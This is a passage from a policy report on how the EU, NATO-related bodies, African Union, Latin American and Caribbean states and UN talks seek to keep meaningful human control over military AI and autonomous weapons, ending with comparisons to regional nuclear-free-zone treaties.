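The procedure is less convincing as a test of human control. Applicants who want a grant will describe their drone as operator-controlled, and the screeners read documents instead of flying prototypes. The principles are also general. IEU Monitoring lists privacy, security and the physical integrity of citizens among those that projects must respect. These are sensible concerns for a trial with volunteers, but they hardly help an expert judge how long an operator needs to recognise a wrong target. Screeners would learn more by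 asking for facts such as what the drone does when it loses contact with its operator and how many drones one person will supervise.

ENAAT, which called the assessments box-ticking, also objects that outsiders cannot see how they work. The Commission can partly answer this, because the regulation requires transparency about the ethics procedure only as far as possible, and defence projects contain real secrets. The Commission publishes a short factsheet on each funded project with its partners, purpose and budget. The factsheets do not record whether the experts flagged the project or what they made the partners change, so readers cannot tell from them whether the screening has ever altered a weapon.

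Secrecy justifies withholding a drone's range or sensor design, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding how many proposals experts flagged, changed or rejected each year. A low number would still be ambiguous, because companies might be avoiding forbidden designs from the start, which would mean the ban was working. Checking this would require comparing the designs that companies submit with those they develop using national money.

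### Who could remove the ban

Because the Fund counts as industrial and research policy, Parliament and the member governments adopted its regulation together, with the governments voting by majority. Removing the ban would require the same public procedure, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its directive alone.

The European Parliament has long wanted limits on autonomous weapons that go beyond a funding condition. In September 2018 a large majority called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In January 2021 Parliament said that lethal autonomous weapons should be used only as a last resort and are lawful only under human control. Neither resolution binds a government, and Parliament has almost no say over national armies. It does vote on the Fund, so the Fund's ban on financing weapons without such control is the clearest case of Parliament's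 view becoming law.

Parliament and the governments have amended the regulation twice, in February 2024 and December 2025, but neither amendment dealt with autonomous weapons. The European Commission has also proposed changes to it as part of a package on defence preparedness, under the treaty's articles on industry and research. It says simpler rules would benefit governments, industry and the Commission itself. If simplification affects human control, it will probably do so through the screening, because each check adds to the paperwork that applicants complain about. A shorter self-assessment could weaken the ban even if its wording stayed the same.

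The ban faces a more predictable danger when the budget period ends in 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed to fold the Fund into a much larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028. The ban will not carry over automatically, so lawmakers have to write it into the new rules to keep it. They could also clarify whether a strike on a crewed tank counts as a strike against humans and whether a drone may have an unsupervised mode. Reopening the wording would be risky for the ban's supporters, because governments that are rearming quickly might prefer a weaker version.

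### A white paper by volunteers

The European Defence Agency's white paper covers some of the engineering that the ban leaves out. It grew out of a September 2023 workshop with more than 200 participants, after which the Agency set up a working group on Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID). The group's members wrote the paper in their own time.

Ten of the 16 named authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Three came from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the Agency. Companies know how developers build and test these systems, so a guideline they helped to write is more likely to be practical. They would also have to pay for strict requirements, which may be one reason why the paper contains many things to consider and very few limits.

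According to the paper's version history, the EU's defence ministries reviewed and approved it after the group submitted it in December 2024. The Agency released it in May 2025. Despite this approval, the paper describes itself as "food for thought" and states that its recommendations create no commitment or obligation for member states.

This official publication criticises earlier texts more sharply than one would expect. It counts about 80 papers from governments, companies and international bodies that list the qualities ethical AI should have, and names NATO and the EU among the bodies that have written on the subject. It calls such lists too abstract for a developer to build from and says they omit values that matter in defence, such as proportionality. Instead, it recommends that each project start by describing one particular system and the people it affects, then turn the values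 at stake into software functions or organisational duties.

A "Value Lead", a named person with training in both ethics and engineering, would guide this work. The Value Lead would be certified by the engineering body IEEE and could lose the certificate for misconduct. This would help human control by making somebody identifiable long before an attack, when developers choose what a system will look for. But the Value Lead belongs to the engineering team, and the proposal does not give this person the power to stop a project.

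### Forty-five properties

The paper centres on a table of 45 properties that a military AI system might need, from accuracy to sustainability. It proposes that ministries write the relevant ones into the technical specification when they buy a system. Before the design is final, the developer would list the risks, link each one to properties and explain how it will reduce the risk. Tests on the finished system would measure whether this worked. Someone in the armed forces would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

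That is a way to turn a principle into a test, and NATO has not yet shown one in public. It works only if the properties can be measured. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) defines each property and, where the group found one, gives a metric.

Some of the metrics are precise. Availability, for instance, is the share of time that a system is working:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

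A system that runs for 95 hours between failures and takes 5 hours to restore is available 95% of the time. The annex calls for five reliability tests, including how a system performs on data slightly different from its training data, whether it detects data that is completely different, and whether its confidence scores are accurate, so that a score of 87 means the software is right 87 times in 100.

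Other metrics could help a reviewer directly if a ministry adapted them. Data timeliness is the gap between the newest record and the present, so a screen could warn an officer that the footage of a target is 50 minutes old. The annex measures explainability by how well an explanation answers a fixed set of questions. A ministry could write those questions itself, including one about what evidence would have changed the recommendation.

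The annex is weakest at measuring the properties closest to human control. Fourteen of the 45 properties have no metric, including autonomy, predictability and observability (how well someone can infer a system's internal state from its outputs). For accountability, the annex refers readers to research. For controllability, which the white paper labels as including meaningful human control, it cites only two international standards documents. The definition of controllability also allows "a human or another external agent" to intervene, so a second machine could satisfy it.

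The entry for governability copies NATO's principle and adds seven measurements, such as data quality, downtime, the number of security breaches and stakeholder surveys. Incident response time comes closest to a test of the off switch. None of the seven shows whether an operator can stop an attack before the weapon hits, so a company could score well on all of them with a drone that nobody can recall.

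The annex is more helpful where it classifies weapons by how much they do alone. It takes five levels from the work of Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two Italian scholars:

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack |
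| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Nothing after activation |

The usual label "in the loop" covers both levels 2 and 3. An officer at level 2 compares options, while an officer at level 3 answers yes or no to a single proposal, which makes it easier to agree without thinking. A contract that required level 2 for attacks on buildings would be more specific than anything in NATO's principles, but the annex sets no maximum level for any kind of target. One requirement in the group's white paper also refers to levels 0 to 5, although the annex defines no level 0.

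### The operator as the last safeguard

The white paper is strongest on the people who use these systems. Its chapter on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, begins by noting that designers often leave the operator to handle whatever the machine cannot. The paper warns against relying on people as the ultimate failsafe. It also asks whether faster decisions made with AI are necessarily better, a question that the 2024 revision of NATO's strategy barely addresses.

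The group wrote 18 human factors requirements, and several address problems that a "human in the loop" rule misses:

- The interface must make clear, throughout a mission, whether the person or the machine is in control.
- Designers should model the situations in which a person is the main backup, including fatigue, boredom, a lost connection and a cyberattack.
- Operators must train often enough, alone and in teams, to keep their skills as the machine takes over more of the work.
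- Armed forces should have a "just culture", in which staff who make honest mistakes can expect fair treatment.

The last requirement addresses the weakness in ASEAN's promise that responsibility never passes to machines. A force that only punishes mistakes encourages staff to hide them, which makes the software look better than it is. The protection excludes malpractice, but the text does not specify whether it covers an officer who refuses a correct recommendation. That matters at least as much when a commander is counting approvals.

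One of the paper's examples applies the rule on training to a network of radars, cameras and microphones that directs weapons against hostile drones. If some sensors fail, the operators lose part of the picture they rely on and need time to rebuild it from other sources. The paper therefore recommends that teams practise with the network and without it, under different combinations of failure. A NATO headquarters could run the same exercise with Maven.

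However, the requirements contain no numbers, such as a minimum time per target, a maximum number of drones per operator or a share of planted errors that a reviewer must catch. According to the paper, they were developed through discussion, not a formal process for defining requirements.

The group also left considerable room for weapons that attack on their own. It accepted that human intervention may be impractical in some urgent or dangerous missions, and asked for ethical guidelines and fail-safe mechanisms in those cases. It recommended more research on how a person can hand authority to a machine during a mission. Its ethical recommendations require developers to follow the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines and which five EU members have since left.

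### An armed drone, requirement by requirement

The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) describes nine situations and uses codes to refer back to the properties and requirements. The eighth, titled "Meaningful Human Control", concerns a drone operator who deploys an autonomous weapon to disable targets or infrastructure. A ministry buying such a drone could use the codes to see what it would have to ask for.

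It would begin with predictability, which the use case marks as a risk. The white paper defines this as the ability to make reliable assumptions about what a system will do, which fairly describes what a commander needs before launching the drone. But the annex has no metric for predictability, so a supplier could neither pass nor fail. The ministry would have to invent a test, such as asking trained operators to predict the drone's choices in 100 simulated missions and counting how often they are right.

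Robustness is easier, because the annex tells testers to introduce errors, simulate attacks and measure the resulting delays and deviations. Traceability also involves practical work for the supplier: documentation for every phase, regular audits and logging of what the system does. Logs could settle disputes like the one over Lavender, but the annex does not specify what they should contain, so the ministry would have to do that in the contract.

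The human factors requirements in the use case include modelling a lost connection. What the drone does then is probably the most important decision in the design, because nobody can control it during that period. Under the requirements, the operator should know what the drone is likely to do, such as continue to the target, select a new one, hover until contact returns, or abort the mission. The use case leaves the choice to each country's rules of engagement and to national and EU doctrine. It therefore accepts a design in which the drone picks a new target by itself while out of contact, provided that the operator has been told beforehand, even though the operator could not stop it.

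The description of the eighth use case says that people must know when they are in control and when they have given control up. The white paper's requirement on interface feedback covers this, but the eighth use case doesn't cite it, although the first does. The eighth also omits the requirement on regular training. Both omissions appear to be oversights, but a buyer who copied its list of codes into a contract would leave out two of the most useful safeguards.

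The paper describes one advantage of full autonomy. An operator could instruct the drone never to fire on people in a certain area and to attack only infrastructure. This would protect people if the software recognised them reliably, including those inside buildings, whom a camera cannot see. The drone might also fall outside the Defence Fund's ban, since its designers would say that it does not strike humans.

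A consortium that applied to the Fund for money to develop the same drone would have to explain how a person would keep meaningful control over strikes on people. The drone's option of selecting a new target without contact with its operator ought to fail that test, and the Commission could refuse the grant. If a ministry ordered the drone with national money, the Fund's conditions would not apply, and the white paper could help only if the ministry chose to use it.

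### Getting a guideline into a contract

| Question | Defence Fund ban | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Lethal autonomous weapons, for strikes on people | Any military AI, including decision support |
| Which decisions? | Choosing a target and attacking it | Design, testing, updates, training and use |
| What must the person be able to do? | Have meaningful control, which has no definition | Know who is in control, anticipate the system and intervene, with no times or thresholds |
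| Who checks? | The Commission and its experts | Nobody, unless a contract names someone |
| What follows a breach? | Refusal or loss of the grant | Nothing, unless a contract provides for it |

The white paper contains parts of the compliance test that the ban lacks, but only the ban carries a penalty. The Commission could combine the two without new legislation, because it can already attach ethics conditions to a grant. It might require every armed drone project to meet the white paper's requirements on the interface and the lost connection, and to show the results before the final payment.

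Defence ministries could go further because they buy the finished weapons, and their purchase contracts can set conditions on systems that the Fund does not finance. A ministry can refuse delivery of a drone that fails a test, which gives a supplier a stronger reason to comply than any principle does. Contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know whether any cite the white paper. Small countries have less bargaining power than large ones, so they would do better to agree on a standard clause, which is the sort of work the Agency exists to organise.

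Aviation offers another way to make requirements binding. A military aircraft needs a certificate from a national airworthiness authority before it enters service, and the European Defence Agency already publishes shared criteria for these certificates. In its use case on certification, the Agency expects defence authorities to agree on new rules for AI, with help from EICACS, an air combat project that the European Defence Fund pays for. Airworthiness authorities have more power than a working group because they can ground an aircraft. But airworthiness concerns only whether a drone is safe to fly. A separate process, called qualification, tests how it performs on a mission, including whether it finds the right target. Human control would have to become part of qualification, and the army that wants the drone usually decides whether it passes.

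Software updates make this harder. The white paper describes an enemy who covers its missile launchers with branches overnight, so that a model trained on earlier pictures no longer recognises them. The air force wants to retrain the model before the next morning's mission, but the full cycle of tests could take longer than that. The white paper says that certifying authorities need new approaches that balance safety against "the strategic interest of the mission and war aims". It proposes defined stages of testing before an updated model is used in live missions, but no minimum set of tests.

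A retrained model that finds more launchers may also mistake more lorries for launchers. Operators who learned to trust yesterday's version would have no way of knowing about the new errors. A contract could require the supplier to keep a fixed set of test images, including civilian vehicles under branches, and forbid the use of any model that does worse on them than the one it replaces. The check could run overnight because it needs only the images and a computer, but the ministry would have to collect the images in peacetime.

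## African, Latin American and Caribbean declarations and the UN talks

A ministry can make a supplier pass such a test only if the supplier wants its business enough. Most governments in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean buy too little military AI to set terms, and few produce it, although Brazil and South Africa have arms industries. Their main influence comes from their votes in the UN General Assembly, where African states hold 54 of the 193 seats and the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean bring the total to 87, or 45%. Since 2023 governments in these regions have adopted common texts on AI or autonomous weapons, which their diplomats use to push for global rules that would also bind producers.

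### Three communiqués from Addis Ababa

The African Union's Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 13 June 2024. It told the African Union Commission, the Union's permanent staff, to study the effects of AI on peace and security "as soon as possible" and to set up an advisory group. It also told the Commission to propose ways of governing AI on the continent, "including its military application", and to report every six months. Amani Africa, a think tank that follows the Council, quotes these instructions in its briefing *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

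Ministers returned to the subject on 20 March 2025 and asked for two more documents, a Common African Position on AI and an African Charter on AI. The charter was the more ambitious request because African Union charters are normally treaties that states ratify. The ministers also proposed a "Watch Center" to monitor AI and keep governments informed. The Commission set up the advisory group that month, nine months after the Council had ordered it, and the group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to work on the common position.

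The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* of 16 April 2026 is the one that mentions human control. In it, ministers support AI rules "aligned with international humanitarian law, and principles of meaningful human control". ASEAN's ministers and NATO did not use the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from campaigners and is the strictest of those in use at the UN. The EU had used it, but only in its grant rules.

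The rest of the sentence is much weaker. The Council "advocates for the progressive development" of "frameworks/charter", and the slash suggests that ministers had not decided between a treaty and something looser. They did not define meaningful human control, set a deadline or instruct any army to act. They also never mentioned autonomous weapons or targeting software, and came closest when they expressed concern about "the potential weaponization of AI".

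The Council could have done more, at least on paper, because it adopted the communiqué under Article 7 of its protocol, in which members promise to carry out its decisions. But none of the communiqué's twenty paragraphs requires an African defence ministry to do anything differently. Five of its instructions are for the Commission, and the only request to member states is to speed up work on the Union's 2024 AI strategy, which is mostly a plan for economic development. The strongest verb, "directs", concerns a possible centre of excellence.

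Dersso and Habu (2026), of Amani Africa, are more generous in *From Optimism to AI Realism*. They see the April meeting as the start of a shift away from the enthusiasm of 2024, when the Council mainly discussed how AI could promote peace. But they want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, AI-driven drones and algorithmic targeting, because drones have become the preferred weapon in several African wars. They also point out that different parts of the Union are working on AI separately, so its policies may contradict one another.

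The Common African Position is late. In April 2026 the Council told the Commission to "expedite" both the position and a study that, in 2024, it had wanted done as soon as possible. No adoption had been made public by early December 2026. The delay is probably due in part to the position's scope, which covers peace, security, democracy and development. In March 2026 the Council told the Commission to include issues relating to women too. African delegations apparently went to the UN talks in Geneva that November without a common position, though a shorter one on weapons alone might have been ready in time.

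Ministers other than defence ministers have led this work. Ethiopia's foreign minister chaired the April meeting, and the head of the Ethiopian AI institute, the chair of the advisory group and a UN information technology official briefed it. African defence ministers have their own committee within the Union, which deals with matters such as its standby force, but the communiqué gives that committee no role.

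### Sovereignty over data and code

The Council devoted more of its April text to technological sovereignty than to human control. Ministers want Africa to "shape and control its AI technology" by keeping data on the continent, securing technology transfer and making suppliers disclose their source code. According to Amani Africa, the continent has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity and risks remaining a consumer of systems designed for other places.

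An army's dependence on a foreign supplier raises questions of both sovereignty and human control. If an African army rents software that analyses drone footage and runs on the supplier's servers abroad, the supplier can cut off the service in a dispute. It can also change the confidence threshold in an update, and the officers who rely on the software may not notice until the alerts look different. The Pentagon has the same worry about its own suppliers, despite its far larger budget.

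Of the Council's three tools, access to source code is the most useful to a weapons reviewer, but code alone reveals little about how a neural network behaves. That depends on the network's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and on the data that produced them. A ministry that received only the code could not tell whether the model confuses a water tanker with a fuel truck. It would learn more from the test results, a description of the training data and permission to run its own tests. Keeping data in the country protects military secrets, but it doesn't give the operator any more evidence.

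Sovereignty can also work against control, because a state that owns its surveillance software answers to no supplier, and perhaps to nobody else. Dersso and Habu want the Council to adopt a broader human rights approach that would cover biometric surveillance, facial recognition and what they call "digital authoritarian tools". They suggest building on the commitments of states that have ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. That would bind those governments on data but not on weapons.

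### AI in the early warning system

The Council's only AI project of its own is adding AI to its Continental Early Warning System. The system, which the 2002 protocol created, collects information on possible conflicts so that the Council can send mediators or peacekeepers before the fighting spreads. In November 2025 the African Union and Africa's regional organisations agreed in Kigali on a roadmap for the project. In April 2026 the Council asked the Commission to add AI tools gradually, for collecting and analysing data, mapping risks, building scenarios and making predictions.

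Software suits some of this work because analysts can't read every local news report, but a program can sort thousands a day and flag a sudden rise in reports of cattle raids or roadblocks. The Council's call for AI in African languages matters here because a model that works only in English and French will miss what local radio reports in Hausa or Tigrinya.

Prediction is harder because outbreaks of violence are rare. In an invented example, the system scores 1,000 districts each month and serious violence breaks out in 20 of them. The software flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the 980 quiet ones, which is 98 districts. The share of alerts that are right is:

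correct alerts / all alerts = 16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

An analyst would have to look into about seven alerts to find one real crisis. After a few months of false alarms, analysts may stop taking alerts seriously, including the 16 that point to real crises. The likely failure in a targeting headquarters is the opposite, because staff there may approve too much. Raising the alert threshold would cut false alarms but miss more real crises, and the Council has not said who should decide.

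Even a good warning has no effect unless governments act on it. African governments have often denied that a crisis was developing on their own territory, and software can't overcome that. It might even give them a new excuse, since they could say the algorithm is biased, which will sometimes be true. The Council asked for "due consideration to ethical governance and capacity constraints" but set no conditions for use. A sensible minimum would be a record of every alert, what the analyst decided, and what happened in the district afterwards. Without it, the Commission could not measure the error rate.

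### Three conferences on autonomous weapons

At three conferences in fourteen months, governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa addressed a narrower subject than the African Union did and asked for something much more specific.

Costa Rica's foreign ministry hosted the first regional conference on autonomous weapons in Belén, near San José, in February 2023. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué, calling for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They also insisted on meaningful human control, to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and ensure accountability. A month later, heads of state and government at the Ibero-American Summit issued a communiqué on the same subject, with the support of Spain and Portugal, both NATO members.

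The members of the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, in September 2023, with the same central request for a binding instrument. Their concerns are partly different because some members have no army, and the main security problem in several others is gangs with smuggled guns. Cheap drones that pick their own targets would endanger those countries even if no government in the region bought one.

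West African states met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024, less than two weeks before a global conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. Their Freetown Communiqué again calls for a binding treaty. Members of the regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States, have fought insurgents for years, so their officers know more about drones in war than most Caribbean officials do. But Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, where some of the worst fighting takes place, had announced that January that they were leaving the bloc.

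Delegations adopted these texts on behalf of whole states, so no individual ministry signed them. Foreign ministries and legal advisers led the work, with help from campaigners and the Red Cross. It is unclear whether defence officials sat in the delegations, but no defence ministry took on a task. Costa Rica had no defence ministry to invite, having abolished its army after its 1948 civil war.

Governments therefore use these texts to demand a law that would bind everybody, but do not bind themselves in the meantime. A state could endorse the Belén Communiqué in February and in March order a drone that nobody can recall after launch.

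The Inter-American defence bodies are the obvious place to close that gap. The Inter-American Defense Board brings officers together to advise the Organization of American States, and the Conference of Defense Ministers of the Americas meets every two years. Neither appears to have adopted a text on military AI comparable to the one ASEAN's ministers adopted in Penang. One likely reason is that the United States belongs to both and has its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", while most Latin American governments have endorsed meaningful human control. A joint text would have to choose one standard or use wording vague enough to cover both. Ministers may also have had more urgent business, such as drug trafficking and disaster relief.

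### What the votes in New York show

UN diplomats first discuss weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which includes all 193 members. The committee sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly, which needs a majority, not consensus, to adopt them. The resolutions are recommendations, so they do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

The UN's First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. An Egyptian delegate, explaining his country's vote in favour, said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Egypt can vote in the committee in New York, but not when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons meet in Geneva, because it signed that treaty in 1981 but never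 ratified it.

African states did not vote as a bloc. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records that Mali and Niger opposed the 2023 resolution, together with Belarus, India and Russia. Mali and Niger both had military governments that were moving closer to Moscow, which probably explains their votes better than any view about autonomous weapons. The regions split again in 2025 over a resolution on the risks of building AI into the command of nuclear weapons, which Mexico and other states proposed, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). It passed by 118 votes to 9, and the UN lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic among the opponents, alongside France, Israel and Russia.

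Support for the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons has stayed high without growing. The General Assembly adopted the 2024 text by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to the UN. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5 for a text that asked the Geneva talks to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 to 6, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In the latest vote, in October 2026, 163 states supported the resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

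These numbers make it hard to credit the regional texts with winning votes. The committee had already reached 164 yes votes in 2023, before the Freetown conference and the African Union's first communiqué on AI. The Belén and Caribbean texts came earlier and may have helped, but most of those governments would probably have voted yes anyway. A shared text more plausibly helps by providing wording. A two-person delegation covering every disarmament subject can read out an agreed paragraph instead of drafting one, and can point to it when a larger state asks for softer language.

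A yes vote also does not commit a government to a treaty, because the 163 states called for negotiations on "an instrument", according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. On the eve of the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). At least thirty governments therefore seem willing to vote for talks without having backed a binding outcome.

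These votes on autonomous weapons leave out most decision-support software. The Assembly has dealt with that software only in a separate set of resolutions on AI in the military domain, beginning with Resolution 79/239 in December 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, proposed that resolution. It affirms that international law applies to military AI from design to use, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It covers both drones and software that generates target lists, but no treaty talks accompany it.

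### Geneva, November 2026

A treaty could emerge from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block what the other 127 want. More than sixty UN members do not belong to the convention.

The convention's expert group finished its text on 5 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described the text as defining these weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The day before, diplomats had doubted that the group would agree on anything because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The text then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, a five-yearly meeting that opened in Geneva on 16 November.

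In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans on weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the delegates by video that the instrument should contain "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). He had set a deadline of the end of 2026.

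An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), lists seven states that proposed that the conference launch negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Three are Latin American, which is the clearest sign that the Belén governments kept working for what they had asked for. None are African or Southeast Asian. Belgium is a NATO member, so at least one ally was willing to go much further than the alliance's six principles.

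The proposal failed. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

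Press reports disagree about what the parties agreed. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), from Paraguay, reported that they would open formal negotiations, whereas Deen's headline called the result a dead end. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was more exact. He said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the parties had agreed to launch the "elaboration of an international instrument" over two years, a wording used because some countries had objected to "negotiate". The Swiss government announced a mandate to begin drafting, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

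The change of verb matters less than it seems. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding treaty five years later. That mandate, however, specified a convention. The Geneva mandate leaves the legal status of the instrument open and asks the expert group to recommend one, which could be a binding protocol. The group also works by consensus, so the governments that refused a treaty in 2026 can block a recommendation for one in 2028.

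### How the UN, the Red Cross and campaigners judged it

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. She thinks a binding instrument is still possible and urged governments to start work the following Monday. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from its task of reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention.

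The International Committee of the Red Cross was more critical, regretting the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). It wants bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on the rest. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, made the same case to the UN Security Council in a speech headlined with the principle that no weapon should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

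Campaigners were more critical. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing because the technology was advancing so quickly. But a diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse".

The diplomat has a point. The group's previous mandate was to formulate "elements" of an instrument, and now it has to produce the instrument itself. Thöni expects the next two years to settle which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states may use under conditions. That would be useful even in a text without legal force, because weapons reviewers in any country could cite it. But the campaigners are probably right about the delay. Armies are buying and fielding these weapons now, and governments rarely agree to ban what their own forces depend on.

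### Ways around the consensus

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to leave the UN framework if the talks stay blocked. One model is the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines, which willing governments negotiated outside the convention in the 1990s. Another option is the General Assembly, where 163 votes are far more than the two-thirds majority needed for its most important decisions. The Assembly launched talks on a nuclear weapons ban in 2016, and 122 states adopted the treaty a year later, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

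A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same problem, since at first it would apply mostly to countries that do not make them. It would still matter to the Belén and Freetown governments because they buy weapons. A law forbidding them to acquire a drone without a working stop function would finally bind their own defence ministries, and a supplier that wanted to sell to a hundred countries might build the function in. But many of those countries buy very little, and the largest buyers would be outside the treaty, which would weaken the supplier's incentive.

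A region can act alone in the meantime. PTI's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) reported that on 2 November 2026 the First Committee voted by 180 to 2, with India and Israel against, for a Pakistani and Belarusian text that treats conventional arms control as mainly a regional matter. India's delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, argued that states' security concerns do not stop at regional borders. His objection applies strongly to AI, because a supplier can update a drone's software from another continent. But a regional treaty would not need US or Russian consent. The governments that met in Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown have so far asked for a global law but have not written a regional one.

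## Whether earlier regional arms rules held

In 1967 Latin American governments agreed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and it is still in force. Southeast Asian governments did the same in 1995. Shared rules have held less well in Europe, where five neighbouring states have left a global ban on landmines and EU members apply their common rules on arms exports differently.

### Two regions without nuclear weapons

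Members of the Latin American agreement, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, may not acquire nuclear weapons or let another country store them on their territory. They must also open all their nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*. Each state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, put seals and cameras on the stores, and check on later visits whether the totals still match. This works because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a plant that makes either is expensive and hard to hide.

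The treaty also created a regional agency, OPANAL, which had the power to carry out special inspections until 1992, when members gave that power to the IAEA alone. OPANAL's General Conference still takes up cases in which a member fails to comply, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Latin American governments wrote the rule themselves but left most of the checking to a global body with trained inspectors.

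No member of the Treaty of Tlatelolco has built a nuclear weapon, but the treaty is only part of the reason. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, stayed outside its full obligations until 1994. Both had run secret enrichment projects under military governments. By the time they accepted the treaty, civilians had returned to power and the two countries had begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants. The treaty may have made it easier for them to keep forgoing nuclear weapons, but it did not bind either country when it was most likely to build one.

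Latin American states cannot stop an outside power from threatening them with nuclear weapons, so the Treaty of Tlatelolco has a protocol for the nuclear powers to sign. All five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have ratified it, promising to respect the zone and not to use nuclear weapons against its members. During the Falklands War of 1982, some British warships sailed for the South Atlantic carrying nuclear depth charges. The British government admitted this in 2003 and said it had kept the weapons out of the islands' territorial waters, in line with the treaty. The protocol may well have influenced where those ships went, although outsiders could not check.

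Southeast Asia's Bangkok Treaty has a similar system for its own members. A commission of all the members deals with suspected breaches. It can refer a case to the IAEA and, if peace is in danger, to the UN Security Council, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty of Bangkok* (2013). If the commission cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority. ASEAN's governments have therefore already accepted that a neighbour's conduct can be put to a vote. Their AI statement does not mention breaches, and this looks more like a choice than a necessity.

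The Bangkok Treaty's protocol for the nuclear powers has failed so far. It would commit them not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any member or anywhere inside the zone. None of the five had signed it three decades after the treaty, The Diplomat (2025) reported. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)* attributes this largely to American and French objections to the unconditional promise and to some of the definitions. The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, so the promise would also restrict submarines far out at sea.

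In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that China and Russia would sign the SEANWFZ protocol and that the United States was reviewing it (The Star, *China, Russia to sign SEANWFZ treaty, US reviewing*, 2025). By September he was praising China's readiness to sign without conditions (The Sun, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page still listed no signature when the organisation stopped updating it in April 2026.

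Southeast Asian states have kept a promise about weapons they never had, but that promise does not bind the countries that have them. A regional rule on military AI would start with much the same limitation, because most of the leading producers are outside the region.

### Five neighbours leave the landmine ban

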